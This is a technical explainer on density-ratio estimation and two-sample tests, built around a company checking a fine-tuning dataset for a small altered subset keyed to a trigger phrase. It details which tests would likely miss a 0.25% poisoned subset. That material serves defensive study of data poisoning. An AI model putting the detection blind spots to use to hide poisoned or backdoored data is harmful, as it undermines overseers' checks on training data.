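The true ratio averages 1 over the reference, because summing w(x)p(x) over all possible examples gives the total probability of Q. The fitted ratio should therefore average about 1 over held-out reference examples. KLIEP forces the average to be 1 on its training data, so only held-out data provides a real check. In the worked example, the average of the true ratio over 20,000 reference examples would usually be within 0.004 of 1. A classifier that gave ordinary answers a probability of 0.51 would clearly fail, with an average of about 1.04. However, a fitted ratio that equals 1 everywhere also passes, so the check detects errors of scale but not a missed bump.

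A more demanding check weights each held-out reference example by its fitted ratio, then trains a new classifier to tell the weighted reference from the candidate. If the ratio is right, the new classifier should do no better than chance, which a permutation test can judge. If the first model had missed the bump, the weighted reference would have about 23 examples above 3.5 and the candidate about 234, a difference the new classifier could find. The new classifier should be a different type of model from the first, since a similar one may miss the same thing.

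The same comparison works within any region, because the weighted share of the reference in that region should match the candidate's share. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) bases a training loss, the balancing loss, on a similar property. The loss weights one dataset by the square root of the ratio and the other by the inverse of that root, so a correct ratio gives both datasets the same weighted total in every region.

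Even the exact ratio can fail the second check where the reference has no examples, because weighting can't create them. The 40 candidate answers above 4.5 usually have no reference answer that could be weighted to represent them. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) describes a related failure in a version of KLIEP that models the logarithm of the ratio as a weighted sum of features. If the candidate's average features lie outside the range that averages of the reference examples' features can reach, the loss has no minimum and the estimate doesn't exist. A trigger phrase that appears in 250 candidate pairs and no reference pairs is enough to cause this. The phrase's coefficient then grows without limit, and the team should treat that as evidence of a difference between the datasets before adding a penalty to suppress it.

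### The density chasm

Ratio estimates also fail when two distributions are very different overall, a problem Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that estimates from classifiers were often badly wrong when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At 20 nats, a typical candidate example is about 500 million times more likely under the candidate distribution than under the reference.

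At such ratios the classification task is too easy to reveal the ratio's size. If the true ratio is a billion and the estimate is a million, the classifier gives a candidate example a probability of 0.999999 instead of 0.999999999. The loss changes by about a millionth, which sampling noise easily hides. Rhodes and colleagues showed this with two bell curves centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. Their model had the correct form and a single parameter, whose best value they could find by grid search. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, so the finite sample alone was enough to cause the error. Each tenfold increase in data reduced the error by roughly the same amount. The divergence between these two curves is only about 13 nats, so estimates can fail below 20 nats, which is only a rough guide.

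In the worked example, the company's altered subset cannot create such a chasm. The altered answers are 8.3 nats from the ordinary ones, but they make up only 0.25% of the candidate, so the candidate as a whole is at most 0.02 nats from the reference. A change that affects nearly every document is more likely to create one. If a new supplier's wording differs from the old one's by an average of 0.01 nats per token, documents of 2,000 tokens would be 20 nats apart, because divergence adds up along a text. An embedding reduces the divergence by discarding information, but if every new answer follows a new template, a classifier may still separate the datasets almost perfectly. The classifier's density ratios would then be unreliable everywhere, including for any altered answers among the new ones.

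*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thin overlap between two distributions from no overlap. With thin overlap, the ratio exists but is hard to estimate. If one distribution produces examples that the other never does, no finite ratio exists for them, and more data will not help. The paper treats the density chasm as a case of thin overlap, where better methods can still help.

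### Telescoping

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to replace one easy classification task with several harder ones. They create intermediate datasets between the two originals, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. If p₀ is the candidate distribution and pₘ the reference, then

p₀(x)/pₘ(x) = [p₀(x)/p₁(x)] · [p₁(x)/p₂(x)] · … · [pₘ₋₁(x)/pₘ(x)]

All the intermediate densities cancel, which gives telescoping its name. The method has three steps:

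1. Pair random examples x₀ and xₘ from the two datasets and blend each pair. For continuous data such as embeddings, the blend is √(1 − αₖ²)·x₀ + αₖ·xₘ, where αₖ rises from 0 to 1. For discrete data, the blend takes some parts from one example and the rest from the other.
2. Train a logistic classifier to distinguish each intermediate dataset from the next.
3. For any x, add up the logarithms of the ratios from all the classifiers.

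On the two bell curves, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. On correlated data with up to 320 dimensions, telescoping measured divergences as large as 80 nats, while the single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20 nats. These tests involved broad differences between distributions and no small altered subset. Telescoping may therefore correct for a new supplier's template, but these tests do not show that it would then find 250 altered answers.

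The method also has drawbacks. The errors of the separate classifiers add up, and each classifier has to score examples unlike the blends it was trained on. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) argues that telescoping leaves part of the chasm in place if there are few steps. Its other objection, that every step requires a separate network, is too strong, because Rhodes and colleagues shared most of the network between steps. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) shows that the divergences of the steps can add up to more than the original divergence, which may significantly reduce the benefit of telescoping.

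Later methods replace the steps with a continuous path. *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) takes the number of steps to infinity. If p_t is the density a fraction t of the way from the reference to the candidate, then

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

A network learns the quantity inside the integral, called the time score, which is the rate at which the log density at x changes along the path. Recent work has mostly made this approach faster and more stable. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) derived a training target that can be computed exactly, which sped up learning, and proved bounds on the error of the resulting ratio. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) addresses the choice of path, which affects accuracy and stability. Computing the integral is slow because it normally requires evaluating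 the network at many points, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates it in a single step.

Some theory also explains why a path helps. *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants* (2023) proves, for a closely related estimation problem, that the error of a single jump can grow exponentially with the distance between the distributions' parameters, while the error along a path grows only polynomially. The polynomial result depends on an ideal "oracle" schedule for the steps.

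### Which errors each loss penalises

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) showed in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that the main direct methods all minimise error measures from the same family. These measures differ in how much weight they give an error at each value of the ratio. Zellinger (2024) compares the weights in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*. At a ratio of c, the weight is 1 for least squares, 1/c for the KL objective and 1/(c(1 + c)) for logistic loss. In the worked example, the true ratio at a score of 4 is about 16. Compared with an error at a ratio of 1, an error at a ratio of 16 counts the same under least squares, 1/16 as much under the KL objective and 1/136 as much under logistic loss.

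None of these losses emphasises accuracy at large ratios, which is where altered examples lie. Zellinger therefore derived losses that do, including one that weights errors at a ratio of c by e²ᶜ. He tested this exponential weight on 484 tasks in which the ratio helps to choose settings for a model that must work on new data. It was among the best methods in 56% of comparisons, against 23% for least squares and 13% for logistic loss. However, its estimates were flatter and, in one illustration, slightly less accurate where the ratio is small. None of the tasks involved detecting a small subset. The exponential weight may also be too extreme for that purpose, since an error at a ratio of 16 would count about ten trillion times as much as one at a ratio of 1. Zellinger's milder weights, which are powers of c, seem safer.

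The balancing loss for tree models is mathematically the same as the exponential loss long used in boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Its weight is c^(−3/2), so it also gives more weight to small ratios, though less strongly than logistic loss does when c is large. *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses the same loss, up to a constant factor, and proves error bounds for finite samples.

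### How fast the error falls

In the mixture model, the density ratio has no upper limit. Older theory often assumed one, but several recent results do not. The bounds for Hellinger trees require only the fitted function to be bounded, not the true one. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) derives error rates for least squares and logistic loss when the ratio is unbounded. According to the paper, logistic loss may be inefficient where the ratio is zero, as it is for a group missing from the candidate dataset. A team worried about omissions may therefore do better to use least squares or to swap the two datasets in the ratio.

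*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) first estimates a relative ratio, which compares one distribution with a blend of both. With an even blend, the ratio q(x)/(½q(x) + ½p(x)) cannot exceed 2. For datasets of equal size, it equals twice the domain classifier's probability c(x). A team whose estimated ratios are unstable can therefore rank examples by c(x) instead, which keeps the same order and cannot become infinite.

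The number of dimensions remains a serious obstacle. Kitazawa proves upper and lower bounds on the error that shrink only as N^(−1/d), where N is the size of the smaller sample and d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes 2ᵈ times as much data, or about 1,000 times with 10 dimensions and over four billion times with 32. For error measures that emphasise large mistakes, such as squared error, the lower bound also grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. In Kitazawa's experiments, errors rose as the number of dimensions increased from 50 to 200, and squared error rose much faster with KL divergence than average error did.

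These rates apply to estimators that assume little about the ratio beyond smoothness. A logistic regression on ten features has only eleven parameters, and if the true ratio has the form the model assumes, about four times as much data halves its error. With 250 altered answers among 100,000, a simple model on a few features may therefore find more than a large network on full embeddings, provided those features differ between altered and ordinary answers.

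## Testing for a difference with classifiers and kernels

A density ratio gives one number per example, but detecting a shift in the whole dataset requires a single number, the test statistic, and a threshold that it rarely exceeds by chance. Most tests use a domain classifier's performance, averages of similarities between pairs of examples, or the largest gap in any single feature. These statistics can lead to very different conclusions on the same data, especially when the altered subset is small.

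### The classifier test

The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) credits the idea of testing with a classifier to the statistician J. H. Friedman. The usual version comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, and works as follows:

1. Split the pooled data at random into a training half and a held-out half, and train a domain classifier on the training half.
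2. Let the classifier guess the source of each held-out example, treating any probability above ½ as "candidate", and compute its accuracy.
3. Raise the alarm if the accuracy is further above ½ than chance explains.

If both datasets come from the same distribution, each guess has an even chance of being right. The accuracy over N held-out examples then has a standard error of 1/(2√N). The company holds out 50,000 examples from each dataset, so N is 100,000 and the standard error is 0.16 percentage points. At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above 50%, or 50.26%.

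Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on text by comparing machine-learning conference papers from different subject categories, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out examples, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories. A kernel test on the same pairs had 88% to 100% power. These were easy cases because the two samples came entirely from different categories.

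### The best possible accuracy

The mixture model limits how accurate any domain classifier can be. Let A be the set of examples that the classifier assigns to the candidate. It is right about candidate examples inside A and reference examples outside it. With equal numbers held out from each dataset,

accuracy = ½Q(A) + ½(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½(Q(A) − P(A))

The largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take, over all possible sets A, is the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q). It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. Since Q − P = ε(R − P), TV(P, Q) equals ε·TV(P, R), and therefore

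best accuracy = ½ + ε·TV(P, R)/2

For the company, ε is 0.0025 and TV(P, R) is at most 1, so the best possible accuracy is 50.125%. That is 0.8 standard errors above chance and well short of the threshold. For small effects, the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab simplifies to

power ≈ Φ(2δ√N − 1.645)

where δ is the gain in accuracy over ½ and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With δ = 0.00125, the power is about 20%. Reaching 80% would take about ten times as much data, or an altered fraction of about 0.8%.

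A trained classifier would probably do worse. The true probability for an ordinary example is 0.4994, so close to ½ that small errors push many ordinary examples to the wrong side. If the classifier effectively guesses at random on ordinary examples, it correctly classifies all 125 held-out altered examples and half of the other 99,875. Its expected accuracy is 50.06%, and the test's power falls to about 11%.

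Accuracy works much better when a change affects every example. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) studies two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and possibly different means. It shows that a test based on the accuracy of a standard linear classifier detects a difference in means at the best possible rate, so a better test could reduce the data required by only a constant factor.

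### Counting where the reference has no examples

The same 125 altered examples are strong evidence if the company counts them separately. Suppose the classifier learns from the training half that altered examples lie in a region where the reference has no examples. The held-out half then has 125 candidate examples in that region and no reference examples. If the datasets had the same distribution, each of the 125 would be equally likely to come from either, and the chance that all 125 came from the candidate would be about 1 in 4 × 10³⁷.

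Five held-out examples in one region, all from the candidate dataset, would be enough to flag a difference at a 5% false alarm rate, since the chance of this is 1 in 32 if the datasets don't differ. The company must choose the region before it looks at the held-out half. If it checks 1,000 regions and divides the 5% among them, it needs 15 examples in one region, all from the candidate.

Counting also works when the altered and ordinary examples overlap. In the one-dimensional example, where ordinary scores centre on 0 and altered scores on 4, the best possible accuracy is 50.124%. But about 117 candidate and 12 reference examples in the held-out half should score above 3.5, a difference of more than nine standard errors. With an accurate classifier, the company can get nearly the same counts by raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 and comparing how many examples from each dataset exceed it.

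The accuracy test usually misses the altered subset, while the other test almost always detects it using the same data and classifier. Accuracy gives equal weight to all 100,000 guesses, so noise from the ordinary examples hides the signal from the altered ones. Sensitivity therefore depends on the choice of statistic as well as the amount of data.

### Using the classifier's scores

Friedman's original proposal compared the classifier's scores for the two datasets rather than its accuracy, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). The paper criticises accuracy tests because they compute the statistic on only part of the data and lose power by reducing each score to a yes or no.

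*AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) uses the difference between the two datasets' average classifier scores as its test statistic. The paper shows that accuracy is a special case in which every score is rounded to 0 or 1. It proves that the scores with the lowest squared error have the highest signal-to-noise ratio, which maximises the test's power in large samples. Logistic loss has the same property when the datasets are equal in size. A team can therefore use ordinary classification software without designing a special training objective.

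With the exact probabilities in the one-dimensional example, the average scores of the two held-out samples would differ by more than nine standard errors. This depends on ordinary examples all scoring very close to 0.5. If estimation errors scattered their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference would be less than three standard errors.

The area under the curve (AUC), another common statistic, has almost the same weakness as accuracy. It is the probability that a random candidate example scores higher than a random reference example. In the mixture it is at most ½ + ε/2, or 50.125% for the company, which is less than one standard error (0.18 points) above chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an altered example with a density ratio of 1,000 counts little more than an ordinary example that ranks near the top.

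A likelihood-ratio statistic adds up the logarithms of the estimated density ratios, so examples with extreme ratios count for more. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) argues that, as samples grow, such a test avoids the information loss of an accuracy test. This advantage depends on estimating the ratios well.

### A trial with altered fractions down to 0.1%

In *Model-Independent Detection of New Physics Signals Using Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier Tests* (2021), Chakravarti, Kuusela and colleagues compared these statistics on the same mixture problem in particle physics. Their reference dataset contained simulated collisions from known processes. Their candidate dataset also contained a small share of collisions that produced a Higgs boson. Both datasets described each collision with the same 15 features. They trained a random forest, a classifier that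 combines many decision trees, and held out 20,000 examples from each dataset.

The table gives the percentage of 50 trials that raised an alarm, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. For the last row, Chakravarti and colleagues trained and scored the classifier on all the data, then repeated both steps on 1,000 shuffled versions to set the threshold.

| Statistic | 15% altered | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 1% | None |
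|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 100 | 98 | 72 | 38 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| AUC | 100 | 98 | 68 | 32 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 100 | 96 | 52 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| AUC, retrained | 100 | 100 | 94 | 56 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

Below 3%, none of these tests had much power, and sampling noise was only part of the reason. At an altered fraction of 5%, the best possible accuracy for a completely distinct subset would be 52.5%, ten standard errors above chance. The accuracy test's 30% power suggests that accuracy was typically only about 0.3 points above chance. It fell short of the possible 2.5-point gain because Higgs collisions resemble ordinary ones and the classifier was imperfect.

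Retraining raised the AUC test's power at the 5% level from 32% to 56% but required training 1,000 extra classifiers. It lowered the likelihood-ratio test's power to 4%, because the random forest had overfitted the examples it was scoring. Splitting the data also involves a trade-off, since using more examples for training produces a better classifier but leaves fewer held-out examples, which makes the test noisier. Kübler and colleagues recommend an even split but say that it is generally not the best one.

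The tests could detect smaller fractions when the datasets were larger. In a further simulation with two million examples in each dataset, they had good power at 0.5% but none at 0.1%. With 20,000 in each, they had little power at 1% and none at 0.5%.

Chakravarti and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples of the expected signal. The best of these tests detected a 3% signal in 80% of trials, but it also raised an alarm in 12% of trials with no signal. When they changed one feature of the real signal so that it no longer matched the labelled examples, that test detected nothing at signal levels of 3% or above. The domain classifier still detected the changed signal in every trial at 7%. A team that has examples of an old attack should therefore run a general comparison as well as a search for similar examples.

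### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel test compares the datasets without training a classifier. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two examples. The Gaussian kernel, a common choice, is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

It equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the width σ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages:

MMD² = average of k within the reference + average of k within the candidate − 2 × average of k between the two

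The averages within each dataset exclude each example's comparison with itself. If the distributions are the same, the three averages cancel apart from sampling noise. If they differ, examples are on average more similar to others from their own dataset than to those from the other. With a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*). With enough data, the test can therefore detect any difference that the representation preserves.

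A small altered subset may require far more data than a team has. The MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two distributions in a space defined by the kernel. Mixing in a fraction ε of altered examples moves the average by ε times the distance from P to R, so

MMD²(P, Q) = ε²·MMD²(P, R)

At the company's altered fraction, the squared discrepancy is 160,000 times smaller than if every example came from R. The noise in the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of each dataset.

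Kernel width affects how easily MMD can detect the difference. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between examples, which is about 0.95 in the one-dimensional example. With 100,000 examples in each dataset, the expected MMD² is then about 1.1 times the standard deviation of its chance variation. This ratio is 0.4 with a width of 0.3 and 2.7 with a width of 3. The wide kernel does best here because all the altered scores lie on the same side and raise the candidate's mean. If half of them were centred on −4 instead, the wide kernel's ratio would fall to 1.4.

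Computation is another obstacle. A full comparison of the company's datasets involves 20 billion pairs of examples, whereas a trained classifier scores each example once. Averaging over blocks of data takes less computation but loses statistical power.

### Learned kernels

*Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) proposed choosing the kernel that maximises the test's power, using one part of the data to choose it and another to run the test. Liu and colleagues extended this to kernels built from neural networks. Their kernel is

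k(x, y) = [(1 − δ)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + δ]·g(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network that extracts features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, g is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. Training maximises the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation. The learned kernel can make fine distinctions in one region and broad ones in another, unlike an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which has the same width everywhere.

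Liu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set meant to match it. With about 1,000 images from each set for training and another 1,000 for testing, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials, compared with 53% for average classifier scores, 45% for classifier accuracy, and 32% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimised width.

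Classifier tests are closely related to kernel tests. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance of a classifier's accuracy from ½ is exactly the MMD for a kernel that depends only on whether the classifier assigns both examples to one particular dataset. They argue that a richer kernel uses the held-out data more efficiently. Kübler and colleagues find that well-tuned classifier scores did better than learned kernels on a large image benchmark, except with very small samples. How well a test is trained may therefore matter more than whether it uses a classifier or a kernel.

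### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each feature

A simpler method tests every number in the representation separately. For one feature, let F_P(z) be the share of reference examples with a value of at most z, and F_Q(z) the same share for the candidate. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

With many features, some gaps will be large by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the overall false alarm rate by the number of features, so with 100 features and an overall rate of 5%, each test uses a rate of 0.05%. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the features are correlated, though it can then be stricter than necessary.

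In the mixture, the true gap cannot exceed ε, which is 0.0025 for the company. With 100,000 examples in each dataset, the threshold for a single feature is 0.0061. Correcting for tests on all 768 numbers in an embedding raises it to about 0.0102. The test will therefore usually miss an altered subset of 0.25%, even if one feature perfectly separates that subset from the rest of the data.

The KS test is weak here because it uses one threshold for the whole range of values. That threshold has to allow for chance gaps near the middle of the distribution, which are much larger than those in the tails. In the one-dimensional example, the true gap is largest at a score of about 2.6, where it is about seven times its own standard error but less than half the KS threshold. Higher criticism avoids this problem by dividing each gap by its own standard error.

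Even with a feature that records whether the trigger phrase occurs, the KS gap is only 0.0025, so the test would not detect a difference, although the phrase occurs in 250 examples from one dataset and none from the other.

Testing features separately can also miss changes in how they combine, such as the swapped refund and delivery answers. A classifier or a suitable kernel could detect these changes from the same features.

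### The *Failing Loudly* benchmark

The 2018 benchmark *Failing Loudly* compared all three kinds of test on images. It used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 unaltered images as the reference and samples of 10 to 10,000 images as the candidate. The altered samples included:

- images with small changes designed to fool a classifier
- images with faint, medium or strong random noise
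- images that were rotated, shifted and enlarged by varying amounts
- samples with some or all images of one class removed
- combinations of image changes with missing classes

Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. For removals, the percentage applied to a single class, so removing 10% of a class took away about 1% of the whole sample. Every test used a 5% false alarm rate, and the results are averages over five random splits.

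The table shows the percentage of changes detected, averaged over all types and strengths. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Here, an untrained one served as a random compressor. The last two rows come from Kübler and colleagues, who repeated the benchmark with automatically tuned models.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
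| KS tests on a label classifier's probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| KS tests on principal components | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Tuned domain model, average scores | 17 | 46 | 67 | 87 |
| Tuned domain classifier, accuracy | 3 | 43 | 59 | 86 |

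The best overall method in the original benchmark ran KS tests on the probabilities from a label classifier, trained to recognise digits or objects. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer and partly caught up with larger samples. It was at a disadvantage because it was trained on half of each small sample, while the label classifier had been trained on at least 40,000 images. The tuned versions show how much of the gap came from the original domain classifier's fixed design and the use of accuracy.

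Even with 10,000 images, the winning method detected faint noise in only 10% of trials and medium noise in 37%, compared with 100% for strong noise. A label classifier learns to ignore faint or medium noise, so its probabilities barely change. Kübler and colleagues confirmed this by training their model on either the label classifier's probabilities or the raw pixels. With 10,000 images, the model detected the faintest noise in 3% of trials using the probabilities and 80% using the pixels. The probabilities were better than the pixels for detecting missing classes when samples were small.

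Detection also improved as more of the sample was affected. With 100 images, the winning method detected 25% of changes when they affected 10% of the sample, 53% when they affected half and 64% when they affected all of it. With 10,000 images, it detected 66%, 85% and 86%. *Failing Loudly* describes changes at the 10% level as hard to detect and suggests that outlier detection might suit them better. For most of its changes, 10% was the smallest fraction tested, which is 40 times the company's 0.25%. The squared MMD is 1,600 times larger at 10% than at 0.25%, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect detection at 0.25%.

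The benchmark also detected an unplanned difference between MNIST's own training and test images. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. This difference was harmless to a digit classifier, so a statistically correct alarm may not indicate a problem worth fixing.

### Later comparisons on medical images and text

In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) found a clear advantage for domain classifiers. They compared a varied reference set of eye photographs with samples from one subgroup, such as lower-quality images or images of women. The reference set already included every kind of image in the subgroup.

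With 100 test images, a test based on average classifier scores detected the quality shift in every trial, while a test using a learned kernel detected it in 22%. The kernel test used smaller images because it requires a lot of computation, but the classifier test detected the shift in 99% of trials with images of that size. The classifier test detected the change in patient sex in 78% of trials with large images and 8% with small ones.

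The result differs from that of *Failing Loudly* largely because Koch and colleagues had a separate training set of 78,126 images. Their sample sizes include only the images used in the final test. When they cut the training set to 1% of its original size, the classifier still had 72% power on the quality shift with 100 test images, compared with 14% for the learned kernel and 3% for KS tests on a diagnostic model's outputs. The classifier also reliably detected a weaker shift, in which low-quality images were five times as likely to be drawn as before.

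Tests on text have been less thorough. *DetAIL* (2022) describes an earlier study that applied KS tests, kernel tests and a least-squares method to document embeddings, and concluded that text needs specially designed detectors. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023) compared 15,000 news articles that excluded sports with samples of 5,000 articles containing varying shares of sports. At 10%, the smallest nonzero share tested, both KS and MMD gave average p-values of 0.01 or less with Doc2Vec, a neural embedding of whole documents. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed, so a low one is evidence of a shift.

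However, some of the tests also gave low p-values when no sports articles were present. With weighted word counts, MMD's average p-value was already 0.00 without any sports articles, so its low p-value at a 10% share doesn't show that it can detect a shift of that size. With Doc2Vec, the averages without sports articles were 0.07 and 0.08, when an accurate test would average about 0.5. One possible cause is that Sodar and Sekseria fitted the representations to the reference articles, which can make any new articles look different. A team can avoid this by fitting the representation on separate data.

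### Which tests suit which changes

The table compares the tests on the main kinds of change. "Measured" marks experimental results, and "theory" marks conclusions from the formulas above or the structure of the test. Entries for the 0.25% trigger assume 100,000 examples in each dataset, with half held out for the classifier tests.

| Change | Domain classifier, accuracy | Domain classifier, scores or counts | Kernel test (MMD) | KS tests with Bonferroni |
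|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input, 10% or more | Measured: weak with 100 images, much better with 10,000 (*Failing Loudly*) | Measured: more power than accuracy from the same model (Kübler and colleagues) | Measured: detects 10% new text, but with false alarms on some representations (Sodar and Sekseria) | Measured: detects 10% new text with most representations tested (Sodar and Sekseria) |
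| Different mix of topics, or a missing group | Theory: an ideal classifier would usually detect a rise in coding questions from 20% to 21% | Measured: reliable for most subgroups with ample training data (Koch and colleagues) | Measured: detects 30% of class removals with 1,000 images (*Failing Loudly*) | Measured: detects 70% of class removals with 10,000 images (*Failing Loudly*) |
| Changed answers to the same prompts | Theory: requires a representation that includes the answers and their link to the prompts | Theory: same requirement | Theory: same requirement | Theory: misses swaps that leave each feature's distribution unchanged |
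| Overlapping subset of 1% to 5% | Measured: 30% power at 5%, 6% at 1% (Chakravarti and colleagues) | Measured: 32% to 38% power at 5%, 4% to 6% at 1% (Chakravarti and colleagues) | Theory: the squared signal shrinks with the square of the fraction | Theory: the gap cannot exceed the altered fraction |
| Trigger phrase in 0.25% of examples | Theory: about 20% power at best | Theory: near-certain detection if the classifier learns the phrase and the team counts high scores | Theory: likely to miss it unless the kernel gives the phrase great weight | Theory: misses it, even with a feature for the phrase |

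## Setting the alarm threshold and validating the detector

The team has to decide how large the output of a domain classifier or a kernel must be to raise an alarm. Accuracy and simple counts have formulas for this threshold. Most other statistics don't, so teams usually find the threshold by shuffling the data.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test works with any statistic:

1. Compute the statistic T on the real reference and candidate datasets.
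2. Pool all the examples, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 199.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as T) / (1 + number of shuffles).
5. Raise the alarm if p is at most 0.05.

With 199 shuffles, this means raising an alarm if at most nine shuffled values reach T. If the two datasets have the same distribution and their examples are independent, the real division is as random as the shuffled ones. T is then equally likely to have any rank among the 200 values, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top ten. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability, meaning that swapping examples between the datasets would not change the probability of the data.

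The smallest possible p-value with 199 shuffles is 1/200. A team that divides a 5% false alarm rate equally among 1,000 features has a threshold of 1/20,000 for each feature, so it needs at least 19,999 shuffles. The shuffles take little computation if the team trains a classifier once and shuffles only the labels of held-out examples. If the classifier scores its own training examples, the team has to retrain it for every shuffle.

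### Near-duplicates and shared sources

Documents are often not independent. Suppose both datasets consist of web pages, with ten pages from each site and no site in both datasets. If all ten pages from a site share a feature, such as a cookie notice, they are effectively one observation. In the real datasets the ten pages are always together, but shuffling scatters them across both datasets, so the shuffled datasets look more alike than two unaltered datasets would. The chance variation between real datasets is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the variation between shuffled ones. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would then raise a false alarm about 30% of the time.

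The remedy is to shuffle whole sites, or whole groups of near-duplicates, instead of single pages. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) follows this rule in testing whether trained models have seen benchmark questions. It counts each group of near-duplicate questions as one unit, and does the same with repeated answers to one question.

This correction can greatly reduce the test's power. If one contributor wrote all 250 of the company's altered pairs, shuffling by contributor treats them as a single unit. One new contributor is weak evidence of tampering, since datasets without altered pairs gain new contributors too. The company would do better to list the large new sources and read samples from each.

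### Honest datasets also differ

Even a valid permutation test only checks whether two distributions are exactly equal, and in practice they never are. Suppose coding questions rise from 20% to 20.5% of the data because customers' interests changed slightly. This harmless change affects twice as much of the dataset as the company's altered subset does. A one-sided test at a 5% false alarm rate detects the change 22% of the time with 10,000 examples in each dataset, 87% of the time with 100,000, and almost always with a million. More data makes the test more sensitive to harmless changes as well as to altered examples.

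Large web image collections can differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a neural network to identify which of three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from. It was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 45.4% for 20 human volunteers. As a control, they trained it to distinguish three sets drawn at random from one collection. The network could sometimes memorise the training images, but its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, so the 84.7% reflects real differences between the collections.

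Text datasets are also easy to tell apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied open datasets that different teams had filtered from Common Crawl. A small language model distinguished C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. With only C4 and FineWeb, it reached about 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. An accuracy of 88% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.76, about 300 times the largest distance that the company's altered subset could cause. Successive datasets from one supplier should be much closer to each other than C4 and FineWeb are, but the supplier may change its software or filters.

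The text datasets differed partly in formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. It fell to 66.0% when a language model rewrote every text with instructions to avoid unnecessary formatting. Processing both datasets with the same software therefore removes some harmless differences, but many remain.

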